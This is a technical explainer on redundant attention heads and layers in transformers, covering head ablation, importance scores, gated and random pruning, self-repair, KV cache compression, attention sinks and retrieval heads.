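# Redundant attention heads and layers in transformers, and their use in pruning and early exit

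## Transformer layers, attention heads and what it means to compress a model

Almost all large language models are transformers, neural networks built from a stack of layers with the same structure. Each layer contains attention heads, small units that carry information from one word of a text to another. Since 2019, researchers have repeatedly removed heads, and later whole layers, from trained models and found that scores on common tests barely changed. They call such parts redundant. To make models cheaper to run, engineers either delete the redundant parts permanently (pruning) or keep them and skip the last layers whenever an earlier layer already gives a good prediction (early exit).

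It is less clear whether these savings come from understanding what heads and layers do, or from removing parts and checking how the test score changes. This matters for AI safety because some people worry that interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, also helps developers build more capable models faster.

### One token's path through the model

Most current language models are decoders, which predict text from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes the decoder GPT-2, including how it is trained and used, in fewer than fifty lines of pseudocode. The part that handles a single token is short enough to follow by hand.

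The model first looks the token up in an embedding matrix, which holds one learned vector for every entry in the vocabulary. GPT-2 adds a second learned vector for the token's position in the text. We call the result h₀. The vector keeps the same length through every layer, hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

Layer 1 has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part takes a normalized copy of h₀ (rescaled so that its numbers have a standard mean and spread), mixes in information from earlier tokens, and adds its output to h₀. The feed-forward part takes a normalized copy of that sum, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the output again. It works on each token alone. If g₁ stands for everything that layer 1 adds, then

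h₁ = h₀ + g₁(h₀)

and layer 2 computes h₂ = h₁ + g₂(h₁), and so on to the top. (Through attention, g also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens, which this notation leaves out.) After the last layer the model normalizes the vector once more and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. That gives every possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum.

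The original 2017 transformer and Google's BERT normalize the running sum itself after each addition. GPT-style models normalize only the copy that goes into each part, so the running sum continues up the stack without being normalized.

The probabilities are also used to calculate perplexity, the usual measure of how much compression has damaged a model. Researchers run the model over an existing text, take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token, average these numbers and exponentiate the average. A lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave a probability of one tenth to each of ten tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 10.

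### Heads, the residual stream and the KV cache

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector the residual stream. At any point in the stack, it is the token's embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, and they saw hints that some heads and neurons do this cancelling.

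An attention head computes a query from the current token's vector, and a key and a value from the vector of every token so far, including the current one. Queries, keys and values are short vectors, often 64 or 128 numbers long. The head takes the inner product of the query with each key, converts these products into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to average the values. A final matrix maps this average back to the width of the residual stream. The weights, which depend only on the query and keys, therefore determine how much of the information in each token's value the head passes on.

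Textbooks usually join the outputs of all heads end to end and multiply the lot by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding up the results, which means that the heads of a layer work independently of one another. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put that sum to use. They write the attention output as

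ξ₁·head₁ + ξ₂·head₂ + … + ξₙ·headₙ

where every ξ is a switch that normally stands at 1. Setting one switch to 0 takes that head out of the sum and leaves the other heads in the layer exactly as they were. Heads in later layers do notice, since their input has changed. Switching a component off like this in a trained model, to see what happens, is an ablation.

In a decoder, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The keys and values of earlier tokens therefore stay the same when a new token arrives, and the software can store them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. This saves a lot of computation, but the cache takes a lot of memory. In a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer, 128 numbers per key and per value, and two bytes per number, each token adds about half a megabyte. A document of 100,000 tokens then takes about 52 gigabytes, several times what the weights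 of such a model usually need. Developers now design models to reduce this memory use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two forms of compressed attention for long contexts.

### Why a layer can come out at all

Written out in full, the last vector of a 32-layer model is a sum:

h₃₂ = h₀ + g₁(h₀) + g₂(h₁) + … + g₃₂(h₃₁)

Each layer adds its own output g(h) to its input h, so deleting layer 20 removes only its g(h) term. The layer becomes the identity map, and layer 21 receives h₁₉, which is still a vector of the right length. If each layer passed on only g(h), h₁₉ and h₂₀ might encode information quite differently, and layer 21 would then be unable to use h₁₉ in place of h₂₀. Adding h preserves the signal from earlier layers while each layer contributes to it. The ability to remove layers is more or less a side effect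 of this term, which *mHC* (2025), a paper on redesigning the connection, calls the identity mapping and credits with keeping large training runs stable.

The right length is a low bar, though. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, spell out what goes wrong. Layer 21 learned its weights on h₂₀, and after the deletion it computes

h₁₉ + g₂₁(h₁₉) in place of h₂₀ + g₂₁(h₂₀).

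Each layer works on the output of the layers below, so removing layer 20 means the next layer receives h₁₉ instead of h₂₀. In general this mismatch should do serious harm, whereas losing one of many independent terms in the sum would hardly matter. The mismatch is small only if layer 20 changed the vector little, so that h₁₉ and h₂₀ are nearly equal. By the same reasoning, early layers should be worse candidates for removal, since the altered vector then passes through all the layers above them. Gromov and colleagues tested this by deleting up to half the layers of some models.

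Some newer models no longer use the plain sum, so results from older models may not carry over. *DeepSeek-V4* replaces it with several parallel streams per token, which a learned matrix mixes at every layer. Removing a layer's own computation leaves the mixing step in place, so the experimenter has to decide whether to remove that too. In Attention Residuals, a design from the Kimi team that *Depth Memory* (2026) summarizes, each layer takes as input a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier layer outputs. Removing one output shifts its weight to the others. In both designs, later layers still receive vectors of the right shape, but the argument about small changes from one layer to the next has to be reworked. Most interpretability tools also tacitly assume a single residual stream and do not transfer directly, according to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026).

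### Four ways to make a model cheaper

Engineers had reasons to shrink language models well before the current ones existed. Gupta and Agrawal (2020), in *Compression of Deep Learning Models for Text*, list memory, response time, battery drain and the sheer awkwardness of shipping huge files to phones. Four methods matter most here:

- Pruning removes weights, heads or layers that contribute little. It can save memory, computation and delay, provided the hardware can skip what is gone.
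- Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16. It mainly saves memory, and often some delay because there is less data to fetch.
- Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". The student saves memory, computation and delay, and the price is another training run.
- Early exit stops the computation at an intermediate layer once the prediction there passes some test, which *Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference* (2026) calls the exit trigger. It saves computation and delay on the tokens that stop early. It saves no memory for weights, because the upper layers must stay loaded for the other tokens.

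Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, measured the first three on Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters. A selection of their figures:

| Version of the model | Tokens per second | Delay | GPU memory | Size on disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41,498 | 955 ms | 20.4 GB | 15.0 GB |
| Half the weights set to zero, anywhere | 42,337 | 938 ms | 20.4 GB | 15.0 GB |
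| Two of every four weights set to zero | 71,194 | 588 ms | 20.4 GB | 15.0 GB |
| Weights in 4 bits (the GPTQ method) | 41,562 | 730 ms | 10.5 GB | 5.4 GB |
| Half the layers removed, then distillation | 78,606 | 548 ms | 13.7 GB | 8.5 GB |

The last row combines two methods, as real projects often do. Nvidia's Minitron removes half the layers and then trains the remaining model with the original as teacher. It is the fastest version in the table but took by far the most compute to make, an estimated 140 hours on a large cluster. Wanda, the pruning method behind the second and third rows, ran in 41 seconds. None of these figures measures how well the compressed model still works.

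### Why scattered zeros rarely bring speed

The second row of the table looks like a mistake. Half the weights are gone and the model runs 2% faster.

Structured pruning removes whole units, such as heads or layers, whereas unstructured pruning removes individual weights. Removing a head deletes its query, key and value matrices and its slice of the output matrix. The remaining matrices are smaller but still ordinary, so any GPU can multiply them faster. Removing a layer is even easier, because the programmer just drops it from a list. Multiplying a head's output by zero saves no time if the machine still computes the head first. When Michel and colleagues physically removed half the heads of a BERT model, it ran up to 17.5% faster on large batches, but only about 2% faster on one example at a time.

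Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero wherever they seem least needed. It is popular because it tends to hurt accuracy less than structured pruning does. But a GPU takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number, and skipping the zeros is hard. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the obstacles. The program has to record where the surviving weights are, and at 50% zeros these records can take up as much memory as the surviving weights, which leaves the total size unchanged. Cleverer encodings shrink the records, but the GPU's slower general-purpose cores must then decode them, and decoding becomes the bottleneck. Tensor cores, the fast units that normally do the multiplying, cannot use irregular gaps. They can exploit one fixed pattern, at most two nonzero weights in every four, which explains the jump in the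 third row.

Model quality collapses before enough weights are zero to make skipping them worthwhile. On a standard text collection, Lu and colleagues report a perplexity of 5.47 for a Llama model with seven billion parameters. Pruning it with Wanda raises the perplexity to 7.79 with 50% scattered zeros and to 214.9 with 70%. The hardware-friendly pattern of two zeros in every four weights also removes half the weights, but raises the perplexity to 11.6.

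This may be changing. Lu and colleagues claim that their program is the first to beat ordinary dense multiplication at around 50% zeros on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory. However, their headline speed-ups (up to 1.64 times for the multiplication and 1.41 times for the whole model) are relative to earlier sparse programs, so they indicate little about the gain over the unpruned model. *Celty* (2026), a paper on the same problem from a month later, still describes the speed-up from unstructured pruning at such levels as modest.

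### What "redundant" means

In 2019 Michel and colleagues described a head as "redundant given the rest of the model" if the model scores about as well without it. By the same definition, a layer is redundant if removing it, while leaving everything else in place, barely lowers the model's score on a stated test.

Suppose two heads each carry a person's name forward to the place where the model needs it. The name still arrives if either head is removed, but not if both are. Each head therefore passes the test for redundancy, even though both were carrying the name. Showing that each of several heads can be removed alone without harm does not show that they can all be removed together.

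The choice of test matters just as much. A head that matters only for matching brackets in computer code will look useless on an English reading test. Michel and colleagues warn that their first results hold only for specific and rather small test sets, so they repeated the ablations on a second set. The effects on the two sets agreed reasonably well but far from perfectly, with a correlation above 0.5.

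Retraining also makes redundancy harder to identify. Many pruning methods train the model a little more after the cut, which can adjust the remaining parts to compensate for what was removed. If removing a layer does harm until the model is retrained, that layer was not redundant in the sense above.

A benchmark score cannot establish that a part does nothing. For that to be true, no later layer could use anything the part adds, on any text, whichever other parts were present.

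## Scoring attention heads and removing the unimportant ones

The most direct way to find out whether a model needs a head is to set the head's switch ξ to 0 and test the model again. Michel and colleagues did this for the heads of two models. The first translates English into French, using one stack of layers, the encoder, to read the English sentence and another, the decoder, to write the French one. It has three kinds of attention, each with 6 layers of 16 heads. Encoder self-attention works within the English sentence, decoder self-attention works within the French words written so far, and encoder-decoder attention carries information from the English sentence to the French one. The second model is BERT, a single encoder with 12 layers of 12 heads, which they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

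### Switching off one head at a time

BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one. The intact model scored 36.05. Of the 96 heads in its encoder, only 8 changed that score by a statistically significant amount when removed, and 4 of the 8 raised it. The largest loss was 0.53 points. At the 1% significance level used, about one head in 96 should appear significant by chance, so the true count may be slightly lower.

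A further experiment reduced one layer at a time to its single best head and left the other layers intact. BERT lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, whichever layer was reduced. The translation model also worked well with most of its layers reduced this way, but reducing the last encoder-decoder layer lowered its score by 13.56 BLEU, enough to ruin the translation. This is probably because that layer is the decoder's last access to the English sentence.

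These figures are slightly too favorable because the researchers picked the best of sixteen heads using the same sentences on which they reported results. When they picked the head using one year's test sentences and measured the loss on another year's, the loss in that layer grew to 18.89 BLEU. Half of the translation model's layers and all of BERT's still showed no significant loss.

### A score from the gradient

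None of this tells an engineer which heads to remove together. BERT has 144 heads and therefore 2¹⁴⁴ possible subsets, so nobody can test them all. Michel and colleagues needed a ranking, and they got one by calculating how steeply the model's loss changes when a switch moves slightly away from 1:

I_h = average over texts x of |∂L(x)/∂ξ_h|

where L(x) is the loss on text x. To turn this into something a computer can calculate cheaply, recall that a layer's attention output is the sum ξ₁·head₁ + ξ₂·head₂ + … Changing ξ_h by a small amount δ changes that sum by δ·head_h. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the sum, meaning the list of slopes of the loss along each of its coordinates. The loss then changes by δ times the inner product of head_h and G, and so

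I_h = average over texts x of |head_h(x) · G(x)|.

For a text of several tokens, the score is the absolute value of the sum of the products over all tokens. G is the same for all heads in a layer because the layer adds their outputs together. The software already computes G during training, so one forward pass and one backward pass through the model give the scores of all heads.

Suppose a layer has two heads and each vector has two numbers. The gradient G is (0.3, 0.1) on text A and (−0.4, −0.1) on text B.

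| | Output on A | Product with G | Output on B | Product with G | I_h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | (2, −1) | 0.5 | (1, 2) | −0.6 | 0.55 |
| Head 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.2 | (1, −1) | −0.3 | 0.25 |

Head 2 has the lower score, so it is removed first. The signs show whether removing a head should lower or raise the loss. On text A, the loss rises with head 1's switch, so removing the head should lower the loss by about 0.5. On text B, removing it should raise the loss by about 0.6. A plain average of 0.5 and −0.6 is −0.05, which would make head 1 look useless. For this reason, Michel and colleagues found it crucial to take the absolute value before averaging. However, a head that raises the loss on every text also gets a high score and is kept.

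Before comparing heads across the model, they divide each score by the root of the summed squares of all scores in its layer. For a layer whose two heads score 0.55 and 0.25, the divisor is √(0.55² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.60, and the scores become 0.91 and 0.41. This keeps heads from ranking higher just because their layer has generally large gradients. Researchers had already used an equivalent score to prune image networks.

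I_h measures the slope of the loss at ξ = 1, but pruning sets ξ to 0, so the estimate is inaccurate if the loss curve bends in between. When two heads carry the same information, turning one down slightly barely changes the loss, so both can get low scores and end up on the list for removal.

### How far pruning goes without retraining

Michel and colleagues removed heads in steps of 10%, lowest scores first, without retraining. The translation model could lose up to 20% of its heads and BERT up to 40% without noticeable harm. Beyond those limits, performance fell sharply. The limit also varied by task, and BERT could lose 60% of its heads in classifying film reviews as positive or negative, but 50% in grammaticality classification or paraphrase detection.

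Ranking heads by I_h worked better than ranking them by the measured effect of removing each one alone, even though I_h only approximates that effect. One likely reason is that removing most heads individually shifts BLEU by a tenth of a point or less, so their order on a small test set is close to random. Small changes show up in the loss on every text.

The savings are modest. Attention accounts for roughly a third of the parameters in both models, so removing 40% of the heads removes about 13% of the parameters. Even the 17.5% speed-up required removing half of BERT's heads, which is more than the model can lose without performing worse on the task used for timing.

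"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" also repeated the pruning at each stage of training a smaller translation model. After one or two passes through the training data, performance fell linearly with the number of heads removed, which means that most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, the model kept 85 to 90% of its original score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

### Letting training choose the heads

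Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, wanted to know what the important heads do. They trained translation models from English into Russian, German and French, each with 48 encoder heads (6 layers of 8), and ranked the heads by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the score of the word the model ranks highest and distributes that score backward through the network. If a neuron's value is the sum of 3 from one input and 1 from another, the first input receives three quarters of its relevance and the second one quarter. In every layer, a few heads came out far ahead of the rest. The researchers looked at where these heads directed their attention and recognized three roles:

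- Positional heads give their largest attention weight to the token immediately before or after, at least 90% of the time.
- Syntactic heads connect words that stand in a grammatical relation. To count, a head had to beat a guess based on the most common distance between such words by at least 10%. In a model trained on film subtitles, the best head for finding a verb's subject was right 77% of the time, against 45% for the guess.
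- One head in the first layer points to rare words. In the subtitle model, in sentences containing a reasonably uncommon word, it picked one of the two rarest tokens 83% of the time.

That left the question of whether the other heads did something vital that was harder to name. To find out, Voita and colleagues gave each encoder head a gate, a learned number that multiplies its output, and continued training the finished model with a penalty on open gates. The obvious penalty is the number of gates that are not zero, known as the L0 norm. Training cannot use it directly, because training follows slopes and a count has none: it stays at 48 while a gate shrinks from 1 to 0.001, then drops to 47 when the gate reaches exactly 0. They got around this with a method that other researchers had developed for single weights:

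1. Make every gate random. For each batch of training text, the software draws the gate's value from a distribution, and training adjusts that distribution's parameters.
2. Make exact zeros possible. The software draws a number between 0 and 1, stretches the range so that it extends slightly below 0 and slightly above 1, and cuts off whatever falls outside. Every draw below 0 becomes exactly 0. This is the Hard Concrete distribution.
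3. Penalize the expected number of open gates. The probability that a gate is open changes smoothly with the parameters, so it does have a slope. Three heads with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 count as 1.5 heads.
4. Minimize the translation loss plus λ times this expected number. Roughly speaking, a gate closes when its head reduces the translation loss by less than λ, so a larger λ closes more gates.

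Nearly all gates ended up either almost always open or almost always closed, so the researchers could delete the closed heads and run the rest as an ordinary transformer. They froze the decoder during this training so that it could not compensate for the removed encoder heads.

Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by 0.15 on the English–Russian news data, and removing 44 lowered it by 0.25 on the easier subtitle data.

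Michel and colleagues had also pruned the encoder on its own, and with 20% of its heads left their model fell from 36 to around 30 BLEU. The two experiments used different models and languages, but the gap between losses of 6 points and 0.15 is far too large for those differences to explain. Retraining with gates has two advantages. Each batch draws a different set of open gates, so training tests combinations of heads and can reveal that a head matters when its only backup is closed. The remaining weights can also adapt. In Voita and colleagues' experiment, some positional heads also began to track syntax as the number of heads shrank.

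So the 38 heads were not necessarily redundant in the strict sense, which requires the rest of the model to stay as it was. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) points out that if the surviving heads change a lot during retraining, they no longer match the original heads one to one, and their roles may reveal little about the roles of heads in the unpruned model.

Pruning heads from a trained model works better than training a model with few heads from the start. Voita and colleagues pruned all three kinds of attention from 144 heads in total to 26 and reached 28.90 BLEU. A model with the same arrangement of heads, trained from scratch, reached 28.41. The heads that can be removed after training seem to be useful during it, though not for the whole of it. *Losing Heads in the Lottery* (2020) reports removing up to three quarters of the heads of a large translation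 model early in training, for an average loss of 0.1 BLEU on Turkish to English. The pruned model ran 1.5 times as fast but took longer to train.

### Do heads survive because of what they do?

Voita and colleagues found that pruning removed the heads with recognizable roles last, and they took this as direct confirmation that these heads are important. But perhaps almost any set of ten heads could have done what these ten did after retraining. The result therefore doesn't show that the heads survived because of their roles, or that understanding the roles would be enough to decide which heads to prune.

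To check this, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, removed heads at random and then retrained. They used an English–Russian model of the same size, trained on the same amount of data, and removing 60% of all its heads lowered BLEU by 0.15. For BERT, removing half the heads lowered average accuracy over four tasks by less than one percentage point. Removing heads at random with retraining therefore eliminated more heads than Michel and colleagues' careful selection without retraining.

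They did not compare random removal with learned gates directly, but the published numbers allow a rough comparison. The last column shows random removal that left almost the same number of heads in each kind of attention as the gates did.

| Heads removed | Learned gates (Voita and colleagues) | Random, across the whole model (Budhraja and colleagues) | Random, close to the gates' proportions (Budhraja and colleagues) |
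|---|---|---|---|
| 48–50% | +0.02 | +0.29 | −0.13 |
| 60% | −0.24 | −0.15 | −0.61 |
| 75% | −0.54 | −0.87 | −1.14 |
| 81–82% | −0.70 | −1.12 | −1.85 |

The figures are changes in BLEU relative to each team's own unpruned model (29.6 and 29.09). Random results vary by about 0.2 from one draw to the next, so small differences are not meaningful. With up to 60% of heads removed, choosing which ones to keep brings no visible benefit. At 75% and above, the gates score 0.3 to 0.4 BLEU higher than random selection, a difference that is probably real but small for a method that learns which heads to keep. In the bottom row, the gates had left only 5 encoder heads, and the last column shows that 5 random encoder heads did much worse. The gated model seems to have worked with so few because of which five were kept.

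Budhraja and colleagues conclude that interpretation "does not strongly inform pruning". Their other experiments support this only for a head's location. Earlier work had rated certain layers as more important, so they compared keeping most heads in those layers with removing most of them. At 40% and 50% removal, removing most of the heads in those layers did slightly better. Location did make some difference in BERT, where removing the middle layers' heads was worse than removing as many from the top and bottom layers in 14 of 16 comparisons. But they did not compare removing a head known to track subjects and verbs with removing a head of no known role in the same layer, so their paper leaves open whether a head's role predicts its importance.

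Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, came closer to testing the roles of heads. They used I_h to prune BERT on nine language tasks, removing heads and feed-forward parts for as long as the model kept 90% of its score. They did this five times per task, changing only the random starting values of the small classifier on top. If pruning uncovers the heads that hold the relevant knowledge of language, the same heads should survive each time, but mostly they did not. Agreement between the five runs ranged from 0.15 to 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

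This is because most heads have a similarly low score I_h at any step, so the method could remove any of them with about equal success.

They then retrained three kinds of reduced model: the parts that pruning kept, a random selection of the same size, and a selection made up mainly of parts that pruning had removed. The random selections mostly did as well as the kept parts. The selections of mainly removed parts averaged 0.67 over the nine tasks, about the same as the best older, non-transformer baseline (0.68), while a BERT with random weights and the same number of parts scored 0.52. The parts that pruning removes therefore still contain much that is useful for a task after some retraining.

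Finally, Prasanna and colleagues asked whether the attention patterns of the heads that survived in all five runs could reflect knowledge of language. The correlation was 0.015, or 0.025 when they also accounted for the size of the attended vectors. This result conflicts with Voita and colleagues' findings less than it seems to, because the two teams treated attention to the previous or next word differently. Prasanna and colleagues set it aside as linguistically trivial, though many of their important heads showed this pattern. Voita and colleagues counted it as a role, and positional heads were among their most important. Both papers are compatible with the view that attention to neighboring words matters a lot and that grammar-tracking heads matter less reliably.

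More generally, attention patterns are a poor basis for judging a head's importance because they show where the head gets its information but not whether later layers use it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews older experiments in which researchers replaced a model's attention weights with very different ones and got the same predictions. It concludes that learning what heads do requires intervening on them.

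On narrow tasks, a head's role is more closely related to whether it survives pruning. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) prunes language models down to what they need for a single kind of sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Most surviving heads in the last layers attend to "Mary", and some of these also directly raise its score. A few others attend to "John" and lower its score. Only a few heads can help with such a specific task, and their roles are easy to see. A broad test mixes thousands of such tasks, and the surviving heads have to serve all of them.

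### Later layers make up for a missing head

A small drop after an ablation can mean that the head did little, as assumed so far, or that it did a lot and something else took over when it was removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. They gave the model prompts asking for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured the importance of each layer's attention part in two ways.

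The direct effect is what the part's own output contributes to the score of the model's top answer. Because the last vector is a sum that includes this output, applying the model's final output step to that term alone gives its contribution. The ablation effect is how much the score changes when the part's output is replaced with its output on an unrelated prompt. In most layers and for most prompts, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect, and outside the late layers the two were barely correlated. One would expect the ablation effect to be at least as large, since it includes the direct contribution plus any damage to later layers that used the information.

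McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer and recorded how the direct effects of all later layers changed. In one example, they ablated the attention part of layer 18. The attention part of layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer, while other attention parts hardly changed. The later feed-forward parts, which lower the top answer's score in the intact model, lowered it less because there was less to counteract. These changes compensate only partly for the ablation, so the score still falls on average. The researchers had trained this model without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training, so the model had not learned to compensate by training with missing parts.

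Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, checked whether this also holds for single heads and ordinary text. They ablated every head of Pythia-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, on a million tokens of its training data, and defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the score. If nothing compensates, ablating it lowers the score by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair appeared in many heads, mostly in later layers, and in models of several families and sizes. It was nearly always incomplete and very noisy. For the same head, later parts of the model compensated fully on one token and hardly at all on another, and sometimes they overcompensated, so the model did better without the head.

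Part of the repair involves no other head or layer doing anything differently. Before the output step, the model divides the last vector by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda derive

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

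If the old score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is only 1.02, the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, instead of the expected −0.5. They attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this effect. Replacing a head's output with zeros, as Michel and colleagues did, makes the effect especially strong because it shortens the vector most reliably. In one head examined closely, on the tokens where it mattered most, zeroing the output shrank the divisor every time, and replacing it with the head's output on other text did so 91% of the time.

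Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and cancel less once the head is removed. Only a few neurons do this on any given prompt, and they differ from prompt to prompt.

Ablating a head alone therefore underestimates what it does in the intact model, because other parts compensate for its loss. This doesn't matter if the goal is to remove only that head, since the compensation will still be there afterward. It becomes a problem when pruning also removes the parts that compensated. This probably contributes to the sharp drop that Michel and colleagues saw after removing the first 20 or 40% of heads, although nobody in these papers tested that link directly. It is also a reason to recalculate the scores after every round of removal.

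### Heads in current language models

Much of the classic evidence on pruning heads comes from translation models and BERT. Most decoder models today are much larger, and people use them to generate long answers in which one wrong step can spoil the result.

*High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) argues that in such models heads in the upper layers matter least. The vectors of different tokens grow more alike toward the top of the stack, and so do their keys. A query then matches all the keys about equally well, so the head roughly averages over all the tokens, which carries little information. Older results found no such difference between the top and bottom layers of BERT, and in the translation model the last encoder-decoder layer was the most sensitive to pruning. A rule about which layers to prune apparently does not transfer from one kind of model to another.

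In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) repeated the single-head experiment on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and one from Meta's Llama 3. They removed one head at a time from four layers and tested each altered model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. Many removals left accuracy unchanged, and many raised it. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, removing one head in layer 15 raised accuracy on counting and probability problems by 16%.

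The authors suggest that some heads add noise and that removing them helps. However, their summary overstates the gains because it compares the intact model with the best of all the altered models for each subject and layer. If removing a head did nothing except decide ten borderline problems by coin toss, the average altered model would get five right, but the best of twelve would typically get seven or eight and look like an improvement.

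Their detailed results for one layer of the same model suggest that something like this is happening. In geometry, removing a single head raised accuracy above the intact model's 49% for eleven of the twelve heads. The 49% was probably an unluckily low result, since it is hard to believe that eleven of the twelve heads harm geometry. In number theory, where the intact model scored 89%, only one removal gave a higher score and most gave a lower one.

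The finding that holds up is that removing a head changes which problems the model solves, even when the total stays about the same. Nguyen and colleagues use this by training a small system on 1,500 problems to predict, from the text of a new problem, which heads to remove. They let the model answer N times, with a different head missing each time, and count the problem as solved if any answer is right. On two sets of test problems, this mostly beat both ordinary random sampling and removing random heads. These problems were new, so picking the best result afterward cannot explain the gain. However, the method saves no computation, and someone still has to identify the right answer among the N.

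The total score can therefore stay the same even when many individual results change. Short mathematics problems are also a poor test of some heads, such as the "retrieval heads" that fetch details from far back in a long document.

In the same experiments, removing head 3 of the first layer reduced the accuracy of several models to nearly zero. Nguyen and colleagues did not investigate why, but they point to earlier work on "super weights", single numbers in the early layers on which a whole language model depends. Removing heads from these models at random would probably do little harm most of the time, but occasionally the loss of a single head would ruin the model.

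## Using the functions of heads to shrink the memory of long-context models

A head that attends only to the last few words may be indispensable, but it does not need keys and values from fifty pages earlier. Engineers can therefore keep every head and delete the unneeded part of its KV cache. On long texts, this saves much more memory than removing whole heads, as Michel and colleagues did in 2019.

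### What one head costs

Each of the 32 layers of Meta's Llama-3-8B has 32 heads that compute queries, but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four query heads share each set. Such a set is called a key-value head. One token therefore takes up

2 (key and value) × 32 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

and a million tokens (2²⁰, to be exact) take up 137 GB. The weights of the whole model need only about 16 GB.

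A single key-value head and its four query heads have about 10.5 MB of weights. Their cache grows by 512 bytes per token, so it outgrows the weights after about 20,000 tokens and reaches 537 MB at a million. All users can share the same weights, but each user's text needs its own cache. The GPU also has to read the entire cache to generate each token, which slows generation.

Models like Llama-3-8B share keys and values between query heads to reduce this reading time. This design is called grouped-query attention, and *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) justifies it by the memory bandwidth needed to load keys and values. An older design used one key-value head for all query heads in a layer, which was fast but could lower quality and make training unstable. Grouped-query attention is a compromise between this and giving every query head its own keys and values.

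Ainslie and colleagues convert a trained model by averaging the key and value matrices within each group of heads, then training it for another 5% of the original number of steps. With 8 groups, Google's T5-XXL took 0.28 seconds per sample instead of 1.51, and its average score fell from 47.2 to 47.1. With a single key-value head, it took 0.24 seconds and scored 46.6. The procedure doesn't depend on what the individual heads do. Averaging the matrices even worked better than keeping those of a single head.

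### Attention sinks

The simplest way to limit the cache is to keep only the most recent tokens in every head. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian et al., 2023) tested this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. With only the last 1,024 tokens in the cache, perplexity was 5,158, which means the model could barely predict the text. Keeping the book's first four tokens along with the last 1,020 reduced perplexity to 5.40.

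When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four words of the book with four line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60, so the first tokens matter mostly because of their position. In most layers of the Llama-2 model they examined, heads gave a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it was. They call such tokens attention sinks. Their explanation is that softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Every later token can attend to the first tokens, so training can easily turn them into sinks.

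Suppose the exponentiated scores are 90 for the first token and 10 for all recent tokens combined. The recent tokens then get a tenth of the weight. If the first token is removed from the cache, they get all of it, and their contribution to the head's output becomes ten times as large. The later layers were not trained on such outputs.

Removing the first tokens harms some models less. Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12.12 to 17.90. Llama-2-7B needed to keep about four of the first tokens to recover, perhaps because its training texts did not all begin with the same token. In a small experiment, a model trained from scratch with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text needed to keep only that token.

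Keeping the sinks let several models generate stable text over four million tokens. But the models can't use tokens that have left the window, so a model that writes fluently on page 300 still can't answer a question about page 1. Answering it requires some heads to keep the older tokens.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for those heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test. They inserted a sentence, such as one recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park, at a random place in a long unrelated text and asked the model about it. While the model answered, they checked each head at each step. A head counts as copying a token if

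1. the token that the model is generating belongs to the inserted sentence, and
2. the head gives its largest attention weight to that same token in the inserted sentence.

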